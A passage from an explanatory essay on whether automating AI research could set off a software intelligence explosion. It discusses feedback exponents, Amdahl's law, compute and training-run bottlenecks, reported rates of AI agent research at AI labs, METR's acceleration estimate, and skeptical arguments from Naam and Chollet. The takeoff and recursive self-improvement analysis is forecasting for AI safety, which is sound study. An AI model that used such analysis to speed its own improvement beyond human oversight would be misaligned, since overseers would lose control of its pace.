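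The floor might not stay at three months. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so AI could gradually shorten its own training runs. Developers can also give an existing model extra training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way round the problem, but say nobody knows how far either approach could go. A developer can use a gain in efficiency to finish training sooner or to train a better model in the same time, but can't get the full benefit of both.

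Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible, since a fall from a year to three months would be noticeable well before anyone could tell whether the returns to research were 0.9 or 1.1.

### Where the equations stop working

Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on these models actually expects infinite capability. People who use them usually think the equation will stop matching events before the date when capability would become infinite. Chips, algorithms and training data all have limits, and an AI might also reach a point where it can't find further ways to improve itself.

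World population is an example of a curve that did this. The economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. More people had more ideas, and better technology could support more people. Anyone who had extended this curve would have predicted an infinite population on a specific date. But according to Kendiukhov, population stopped following the curve around 1970.

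The equation was still useful before then because it described the acceleration better than an ordinary exponential would have. It could be useful for AI in the same way. Ord points out that even if it fits only briefly, capability may increase by many orders of magnitude in that period.

Some forecasts estimate how much progress could fit into a year. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Other forecasts use a mathematical singularity, the point at which growth in a model becomes infinite. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second loop, in which better AI increases economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, the singularity occurred within six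 years if AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

Progress could become too fast to manage even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed at ten, the curve would keep the same shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks this alone could introduce many of the same dangers.

### What exactly would explode?

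In Solomonoff's example, the speed of computers grows. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He imagines a simulated world inhabited by AIs. If faster computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the AIs speed up until their activity is too fast to follow. Hutter doubts that people could recognise any rise in intelligence after that point.

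Extra speed can still lead to better decisions, because an AI that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to consider each observation. But there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same information, and some problems have a best answer that no amount of speed can improve. In a world of only noughts and crosses, players would soon find a perfect strategy, and a speed explosion would just let them play it faster.

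The equation with r = 1 + λ − β has a similar limitation. Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this equation, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

Tadepalli is less comfortable with treating quantity as a substitute for quality. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may add much less than the equation predicts, at least until the copies can do the hardest parts of the work.

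The loop could also strengthen some abilities and leave others behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad skills that make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skills have to improve for the loop to continue. AI might keep getting better at research whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, while its progress in messier work stayed slow for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although an AI that was good enough at improving algorithms might eventually find a way to learn the other skills.

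## What happens when the last research tasks are automated

People still do part of the work in AI research, and their part limits the speed of the whole. This helps explain why AI companies can get far more code out of AI without speeding up their research nearly as much. But by the same reasoning, research could speed up enormously once AI takes over the last few tasks.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The rest takes just as long, no matter how many are added. The same rule applies to a research team that hands some of its work to AI.

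Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times as fast as before.

More generally, let f be the share of the original time that AI takes over, and let s be how many times faster AI does it. If the project used to take one unit of time, people's part now takes 1 − f and AI's part takes f/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by

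1/((1 − f) + f/s).

The table uses s = 100. The last column shows the most any AI could achieve at each level of automation, even if its part took no time.

| Share of the work automated | Length of a 100-day project | Speed-up | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 day | 100 | None |

If AI took over another tenth of the original work every year, research would be twice as fast after five years, about five times as fast after eight, nine times as fast after nine and 100 times as fast after ten. The pace would rise 50-fold in the second five years, though a forecaster who had seen it double in the first five might expect it only to double again.

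This late jump doesn't require feedback from better AI to research. Without that feedback, research would continue at 100 times its old speed, and whether it kept accelerating would depend on the growth exponent.

This result from Amdahl's law depends on the assumptions that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, that more of one kind of work can't make up for less of another, and that only labour is scarce. The table also depends on the assumption that AI does every task it takes over equally fast.

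### Slow tasks and substitutes

The last tasks are probably the ones AI finds hardest, so it may not do them 100 times as fast as humans. If AI did the final tenth of the work at only twice human speed, the project would take 5.9 days, and the overall speed-up would be 17 times. Automating the last tenth would then roughly double the pace of research instead of multiplying it by 11.

AI can also help people with a task before it can automate it, so part of the jump would come early. If an assistant let people do the final tenth twice as fast, research would be 17 times as fast before that tenth was automated.

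Substitution spreads out the gains even more. A team whose experts have little time to choose experiments could run many extra ones and choose them less carefully. Economists measure how easily this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is 0 if every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and higher if a team can replace one kind of work with another. If the team divides its time as well as possible, the speed-up is

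[(1 − f) + f · s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^f.

| Share automated | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) | Easier substitution (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| 99% | 50 | 84 | 95 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With easier substitution, automating the last tenth of the work raises the pace of research from 63 to 100 times the original, which is hardly a jump. But research is already ten times as fast when half the work is automated. So anyone who expects a dramatic finish because the remaining human work holds everything back should also expect modest gains until then, since large early gains leave less to gain later.

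Economists call hard-to-replace tasks "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, fits a model with weak links to the history of the American economy. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. This is a good reason to be careful about extrapolating from a few automated tasks to a whole economy. It applies less to AI research, which mostly happens on computers and might run out of weak links much sooner.

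### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company doesn't get more chips by automating its staff.

Suppose people spend 20 days of the 100-day project waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does 90% of the other work 100 times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 3.5. If AI does all of the other work at that speed, the factor is 4.8. The jump at the end almost disappears because the experiments take up nearly all the remaining time.

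A less rigid model lets researchers make up for scarce computing power to some extent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If the computing power a company uses for research and development stays fixed while effective labour grows 100-fold, progress becomes about 13 times as fast. Applying the same relationship to the speed-ups from Amdahl's law makes progress 1.5, 3.4, 8.6 and 12.6 times as fast when AI does 50%, 90%, 99% and 100% of the labour. Automating the last tenth still matters a good deal, but it speeds up progress by a factor of less than four, rather than the 11 that Amdahl's law alone gives.

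Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to get around a shortage of computing power. AI researchers could learn more from small experiments and design each one more carefully. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little testing, such as better software around a finished model. And as algorithms get more efficient, each experiment might need less computing power.

AI researchers and their experiments both need chips, so a company that uses half its chips to design experiments has only half left to run them. This may still be worthwhile if the researchers would otherwise waste most of their experiments, but the gain can't continue indefinitely, because there is a limit to how well experiments can be chosen.

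It is also unclear whether more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 test runs, each using a hundredth as much as its largest training run. When efficiency doubles, it can run 200 tests of models as good as last year's. But if it uses the gain to make its best model better, and needs to test new ideas with a hundredth of the compute used to train that model, it can still run only 100.

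Whitfill and Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, the two were good substitutes. When they measured it relative to the size of the largest models, the two were barely substitutes. They can't tell from their data which measure is right, so the most important question about this bottleneck, whether more research labor can make up for limited computing power, is still open.

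Small experiments can mislead as well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A team that tested it only on small models might discard it. If much past progress came from designs like this, that progress may overstate what a company with a fixed stock of chips could achieve.

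Davidson accepts the objection but guesses that the effect is small. He thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain should come from growth in scale. His argument rests on a guess about how companies measure progress, so he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

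### The length of a training run

Training a leading model can take three months. If a company spends nine months preparing each model and three months training it, doing all the preparation 100 times as fast shortens the cycle from 12 months to about 3.1. New models would then arrive 3.9 times as often, and even instant preparation would make them arrive only four times as often.

Overlapping training runs lets a company produce models more often without shortening the generation time. If each run takes three months, a company with enough chips for three runs at once can start one every month and get twelve new models a year. But researchers still have to wait three months before a design becomes a model that can help them.

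Eth and Davidson propose shorter training runs and extra training for existing models. If the company in the example used its entire gain from more efficient algorithms to shorten the run to six weeks, it could produce models 7.5 times as fast.

There is fairly good evidence that extra training can make a model much more capable. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. Pretraining "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) published the losses of Anthropic's models and compared them with the models' abilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version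 of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly identical losses but scored 127 and 149.

Developers could therefore improve their models a great deal without improving pretraining, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning takes time and computing power of its own, but developers probably don't have to wait for a three-month pretraining run before each useful improvement.

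### Davidson's 2023 model and its successors

Tom Davidson built an influential model of these bottlenecks in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, to when it could do all of them.

In the model, companies train AI with increasing amounts of "effective" computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. AI then takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and software research, which brings the next increase sooner. Tasks that still require people hold back the others, but investors also spend more as AI becomes more valuable. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do every task would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI to do a fifth of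 them. He thought the transition between those two levels had about a 50% chance of taking less than three years and a 25% chance of taking less than one.

Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model added a fuller account of how the economy invests in AI and benefits from it. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, built a model that treats the automation of coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose good ideas. Davidson's later work focuses on software research with a fixed stock of chips, and uses estimates of the returns to research that weren't available in 2023.

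Davidson also had to guess how quickly AI would take over research tasks. AI companies now publish some of their own figures.

### How much research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

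Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the same report's figures for broader categories, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

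The weakest of these skills limits what the agents can do overall. Suppose that a project consists of equal amounts of monitoring, launching and serving code, and that AI instantly does the share of each that it can complete successfully while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project would then run 1.9 times as fast. If the agents became perfect at monitoring but improved at nothing else, it would still run only 2.1 times as fast. If they had to complete one task of each kind without help, and failures were independent, they would succeed at all three only about 7% of the time.

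The 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. It leaves out work that nobody delegated, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks may have changed since March. The figure doesn't include the time researchers spent explaining a task, checking the result or repairing a failure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so automation isn't necessarily the cause. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agent use, and named computing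 power and the tasks hardest to automate as likely bottlenecks.

By October each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. But according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's best models had been gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's estimate for leading models since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and models, and models released in October can't yet reflect much of October's work.

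Another rough estimate comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.3 times as fast, and the answer about computing power implies a factor of about 1.2. People aren't very good at answering hypothetical questions, and a team could miss its colleagues for reasons other than speed. Still, both estimates are much lower than the growth in agent use would suggest.

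Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August 2026 and taken some part in over 90%. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Its help with the other work probably matters more for now.

### Has research as a whole become faster?

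The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

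METR's main measurement, based on Anthropic's index, showed growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

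A doubling is much less than the speedup Anthropic's employees perceive in their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* earlier said that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

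Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile the figures. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole would run twice as fast. To double the pace again, AI would have to speed up 82% of the process by the same factor, another 27 percentage points. The next doubling, to eight times the original pace, would take only 14 points more. If this description is right, a modest speed-up now is consistent with a large one later. But employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may now produce a lot of code that doesn't matter much.

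METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training runs had not caused Anthropic's speedup. Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing power the company uses for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong reason to give them more computing power to match. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra computing power is counted. The objection matters because a company that runs short of chips can't keep increasing computing power along with labour.

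In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research on them. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026), on LessWrong, noted that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more computing power.

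This makes it more plausible that a company could keep improving its models without ever-larger training runs. But it doesn't show that research can speed up without more chips, because a total for finished models leaves out the computing power used by failed experiments and the agents that helped plan them. McCandlish also said computing power was still an important foundation for AI research.

Another sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of code had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This finding covers less than a year and only one stage of training. Loss also tracks ability only loosely, since in Kaplan's comparison GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points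 less.

Research can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. The speedup came around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length, and well before agents did much research. A good idea from a person can evidently double the pace too, so a doubling at one company doesn't show that AI caused it.

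### The tasks that remain

METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong. He also argues that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably finish in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

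The work that AI hasn't taken over is mostly judgement. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at recognising promising ideas, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

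AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

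Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures are informative, because an agent that gives up on a good idea too early wastes the work it has already done. Better judgement, unlike faster coding, could prevent that. It would also make agents' existing coding ability more valuable, since they could use it for days without a person to redirect them.

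## Why the last part can be the slowest

People usually do the easy parts of a job first. Suppose a team has ten problems that would take it one week, two weeks and so on up to ten. If it starts with the easiest, it solves half of them in the first 15 of the project's 55 weeks, and the last one takes 18% of the time. The reverse order would take the same total time, but the last problems would be the quickest to solve. Teams rarely choose that order, because easy problems bring results sooner and often teach something useful for the hard ones.

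The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. As an example, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Stricter safety rules probably explain some of that drop. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. This seems right, but AI might still solve them much faster than people would.

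### The last tenth and the extra digit

Programmers have long joked that the first 90% of the code takes 90% of the time and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%, meaning that the last tenth of the work takes as long as the first nine tenths. The early work makes the program handle ordinary cases, and the later work covers odd inputs, rare errors and parts that fail only in combination. Programmers tend to leave most of this later work out of the schedule because they haven't met those problems yet.

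Reliability often works the same way. Raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 attempts, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine more, though each step removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Engineers fix the common causes first, so each later fix prevents fewer failures. If every tenfold reduction in failures takes a year, the second step takes as long as the first but prevents a tenth as many failures.

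An extra digit of reliability can take more work than the one before, because rare failures are hard to find. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in 1,000 miles, a team needs about 3,000 miles of driving without a failure. To be as confident that it fails less than once in a million miles, the team needs about three million. An extra digit can also take little work if one change fixes many failures at once, as the checker did in the 100-step task.

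### Self-driving cars

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. By the end of 2010 its cars had completed ten 100-mile routes in California, with a person ready to take over. The company, by then called Waymo, took about ten more years to open a service without safety drivers to the public, which it did in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020.

The delay is less surprising if we count reliability in nines. A car that needs help once every 100 miles drives 99% of its miles without trouble. If the goal is one failure in a million miles, or 99.9999%, the car has two of the six nines it needs. If each nine takes about the same amount of work, two thirds of the work remains.

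Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its rival Cruise also launched in San Francisco in 2022, but Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise pulled its cars off the streets in autumn 2023 over its handling of an accident.

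Once the cars were good enough, the service grew quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, repeats Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. Self-driving cars became reliable slowly in the last stretch, and then their usefulness jumped. They had almost no paying passengers for a decade, and then ridership grew tenfold in about two years.

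Waymo also started with the easier places. Phoenix has wide streets and little rain, and the company didn't reach snowy Denver until 2026, the same year it launched a vehicle better equipped for extreme weather. Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, so it is apparently still fixing the rarer failures.

Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. In November 2026 Waymo's cars still couldn't serve Los Angeles International Airport, which had said it would admit them after finishing a much-delayed passenger train. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that the finance chief of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. His reasons included hardware, regulation and a public backlash against AI. AI research inside a company would avoid some of these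 obstacles, since it doesn't need a city's permission.

### A puzzle with harder pieces

The jigsaw model can include rising difficulty. In its basic form, the time to place a piece is proportional to the number left, and the last tenth of the pieces takes about 1% of the total. Now suppose that the pieces also get harder as (n/remaining)^a, where n is the number of pieces in the puzzle and a sets how steeply the difficulty rises. Then

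time for the next piece = c × remaining × (n/remaining)^a,

where c is a constant. In a large puzzle, the last fraction f of the pieces takes f^(2−a) of the total time, provided a is less than 2.

| a | Difficulty with a tenth left | Time for the first tenth | Time for the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 15% | 3% |
| 1 | 10 times | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 5% | 32% |
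| 1.7 | 50 times | 3% | 50% |

At a = 1, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the shrinking search, and every piece takes equally long. The end goes faster than average when a is below 1 and slower when a is above 1. The landscape with 100 pieces of blue sky behaves like a puzzle where a is about 1.5, and the programmers' joke corresponds to a value of about 1.7.

At a = 2, the formula no longer applies, but adding up the times for 1,000 pieces shows that the last 100 take 69% of the total. Going from 1,000 loose pieces to 100 takes about as long as going from 100 to 10. The pattern is the same as when each added digit of reliability takes the same effort.

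All of this assumes that the solver works at a constant speed. With a = 1.5, a team that would need 20 years at its starting speed would spend 13.7 of them on the first nine tenths of the project and 6.3 on the last tenth. If the team's speed doubles every two years, it finishes in six years and does the last tenth in 11 months. The last tenth still takes 16% of the total time, so it is slower than average, but the project ends 14 years sooner than the team's original speed would suggest.

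Feedback can reverse the result. Suppose the solver's speed grows as (n/remaining)^b, perhaps because each finished part helps with the next. The last fraction f of the work then takes f^(2−a+b) of the total time. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, the last tenth takes only 3%. When that tenth begins, the pieces are 32 times as hard and the solver is only ten times as fast, but each search is also a tenth as long.

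In this model, the finish is faster than average whenever b is greater than a − 1. If the box is so full of stray pieces that the search doesn't shrink, b has to be greater than a. A solver who can't rule out bad ideas therefore has to improve much faster to get the same quick finish.

A short post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, describes a similar balance in real research, where ideas get harder to find but the ways of finding them improve. It argues that the improvements have generally more than made up for the difficulty, since growth has accelerated over the long run, even if it has slowed in the last 50 years.

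### Does research need ever more effort?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this balance in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They divided the percentage rate of progress by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold. Research on better corn seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the growth rate of corn yields fell by more than half. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and productivity growth has slowed, so each unit of effort now contributes about a forty-first as much growth as it did then. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. One of the few exceptions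 Bloom and colleagues found was cotton, where research became slightly more productive if they also counted work on protecting the crop.

These figures are strong evidence that a fixed team would slow down, but an AI workforce wouldn't be fixed. Chips are a good illustration. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by less than 7%, so the returns to research, in the sense used for AI efficiency above, were about 5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the whole economy. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only in the second did they get harder fast enough to keep a feedback loop below the threshold of 1. (Neither figure is an estimate for AI, because denser chips don't do the research on their successors.)

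The finding also depends on how progress is measured. The OECD points out that it concerns proportional improvements, such as another doubling. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so in absolute terms the average researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by counting patents. In 45 years of data on American firms, patents per unit of research spending rose on average. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the increase at 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to rule out a flat trend, and reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled. Fort and colleagues also found that firms' growth had declined for a given level of patenting. The Asterisk article attributes this decline to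 a change in markets, where the most productive firms no longer win customers from others as easily as they did.

This is a reasonable challenge to the figures for the whole economy, but weak markets don't explain the chip figures well, because chip density is a technical measure. The dispute also matters less for AI research than for the economy. If markets are the bottleneck, a large AI workforce could produce inventions that take years to reach customers, but an AI company can use its own discoveries in its next model.

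Another explanation is that the average ability of researchers has fallen. Ekerdt and Wu (2025), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that it fell by 48% in the United States between 1960 and 2017, mainly because a much larger share of the population went to college. Allowing for this raises their example forecast of long-run productivity growth from 0.58% to 1.08% a year. AI shouldn't have the same problem, since every copy of a model is equally able.

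### Naam's argument about designing minds

Ramez Naam also thinks the difficulty of designing a better mind may rise so steeply that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. His argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* starts with chemistry, where exactly simulating more than a few electrons is still impractical, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the number of particles doubles.

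Suppose intelligence follows the same rule, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. A human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI can solve a design problem twice as hard as the team could, but the successor it designs is only 41% more intelligent. The next gain is 19%, the one after that is 9%, and intelligence levels off at 4, twice that of the first AI.

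Intelligence levels off whenever difficulty rises faster than intelligence, but the ceiling may be very high. If difficulty rises as intelligence to the power of 1.2 instead of 2, intelligence levels off at 64 times that of the human team. At a power of 1.1, it levels off at 2,048 times. Naam counts both as cases with no takeoff because growth eventually stops, but people living through either would probably call it a takeoff.

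The ceiling also depends on each AI having only a fixed amount of work to put into its successor. If AIs could keep adding to the same design, there would be no ceiling. With Naam's power of 2, an AI twice as intelligent would work twice as fast but would have to do twice as much work for each further point of intelligence, so intelligence would rise at a constant rate and not explode. So Naam's doubt about a runaway is still justified without the ceiling, as long as designing minds is that hard and the number of AIs stays fixed.

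In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern similarly objects to the assumption of a fixed amount of work, because an AI could use more computing power. Gwern also criticizes the first version of Naam's post, in which the AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That made no sense, because the AI could have copied itself. Naam's revised figures avoid this problem.

Naam's example is the chip-maker Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant. The case shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce explosive growth. But it is weaker evidence about a loop in which AI does all the work, because Intel's human engineers weren't doubling in speed every two years.

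### Chollet's argument that science is linear

The AI researcher François Chollet claimed more broadly that science advances at a roughly constant rate even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers grow exponentially. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, judged that physics had progressed no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He thought computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while the stock of good algorithms was only a few times better.

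To explain this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each assigned a random importance and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time with 100 units of effort each and chose the most valuable set of discoveries they could make with it. On average, the first researcher made discoveries worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

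Chollet concluded that discoveries get exponentially harder, so exponentially growing effort yields only linear progress. His numbers don't support this very well. The second researcher achieved 61% less than the first, but the third achieved only 21% less than the second, whereas an exponential decline would drop by the same percentage each time. The results are closer to a square-root rule, where four times the total effort brings twice the total progress. Given the first researcher's 801, that rule predicts 332 and 255 for the next two. Under a square-root rule, exponentially growing effort still produces exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until the best discoveries run out.

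The simulation is more convincing about the end of a field. With a large pool of discoveries and the same assumptions, the last tenth of the total importance takes about 37% of the effort, because each remaining discovery is minor and takes a lot of effort.

Chollet then imagined an AI that gets faster with each discovery, but whose discoveries shrink by a constant factor each time, so its progress eventually falls towards zero. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives an example in which each gain in intelligence is half the last, so the total never more than doubles. Chollet allowed that an AI with enough big discoveries ahead of it could grow exponentially at first. He also accepted that new fields provide more discoveries to make, as happened with the transistor, but he expected new fields to become harder to find as well. He had no data for the model and advised readers to treat it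 as something from "a random blog".

Later evidence somewhat supports the general idea. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance on the usual scales.

### Small gains with large effects

Gwern's main reply to arguments like Naam's is that a small gain in ability can have a large effect. The best chess program of 2016 had a rating that implied a 94% score per game against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Likewise, a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes may gain a decisive advantage if its profit margin is only a few per cent.

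Gwern also points out that a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans ended up in control of the planet. Diminishing returns may therefore slow the arrival of greater intelligence, but they don't make its effects small.

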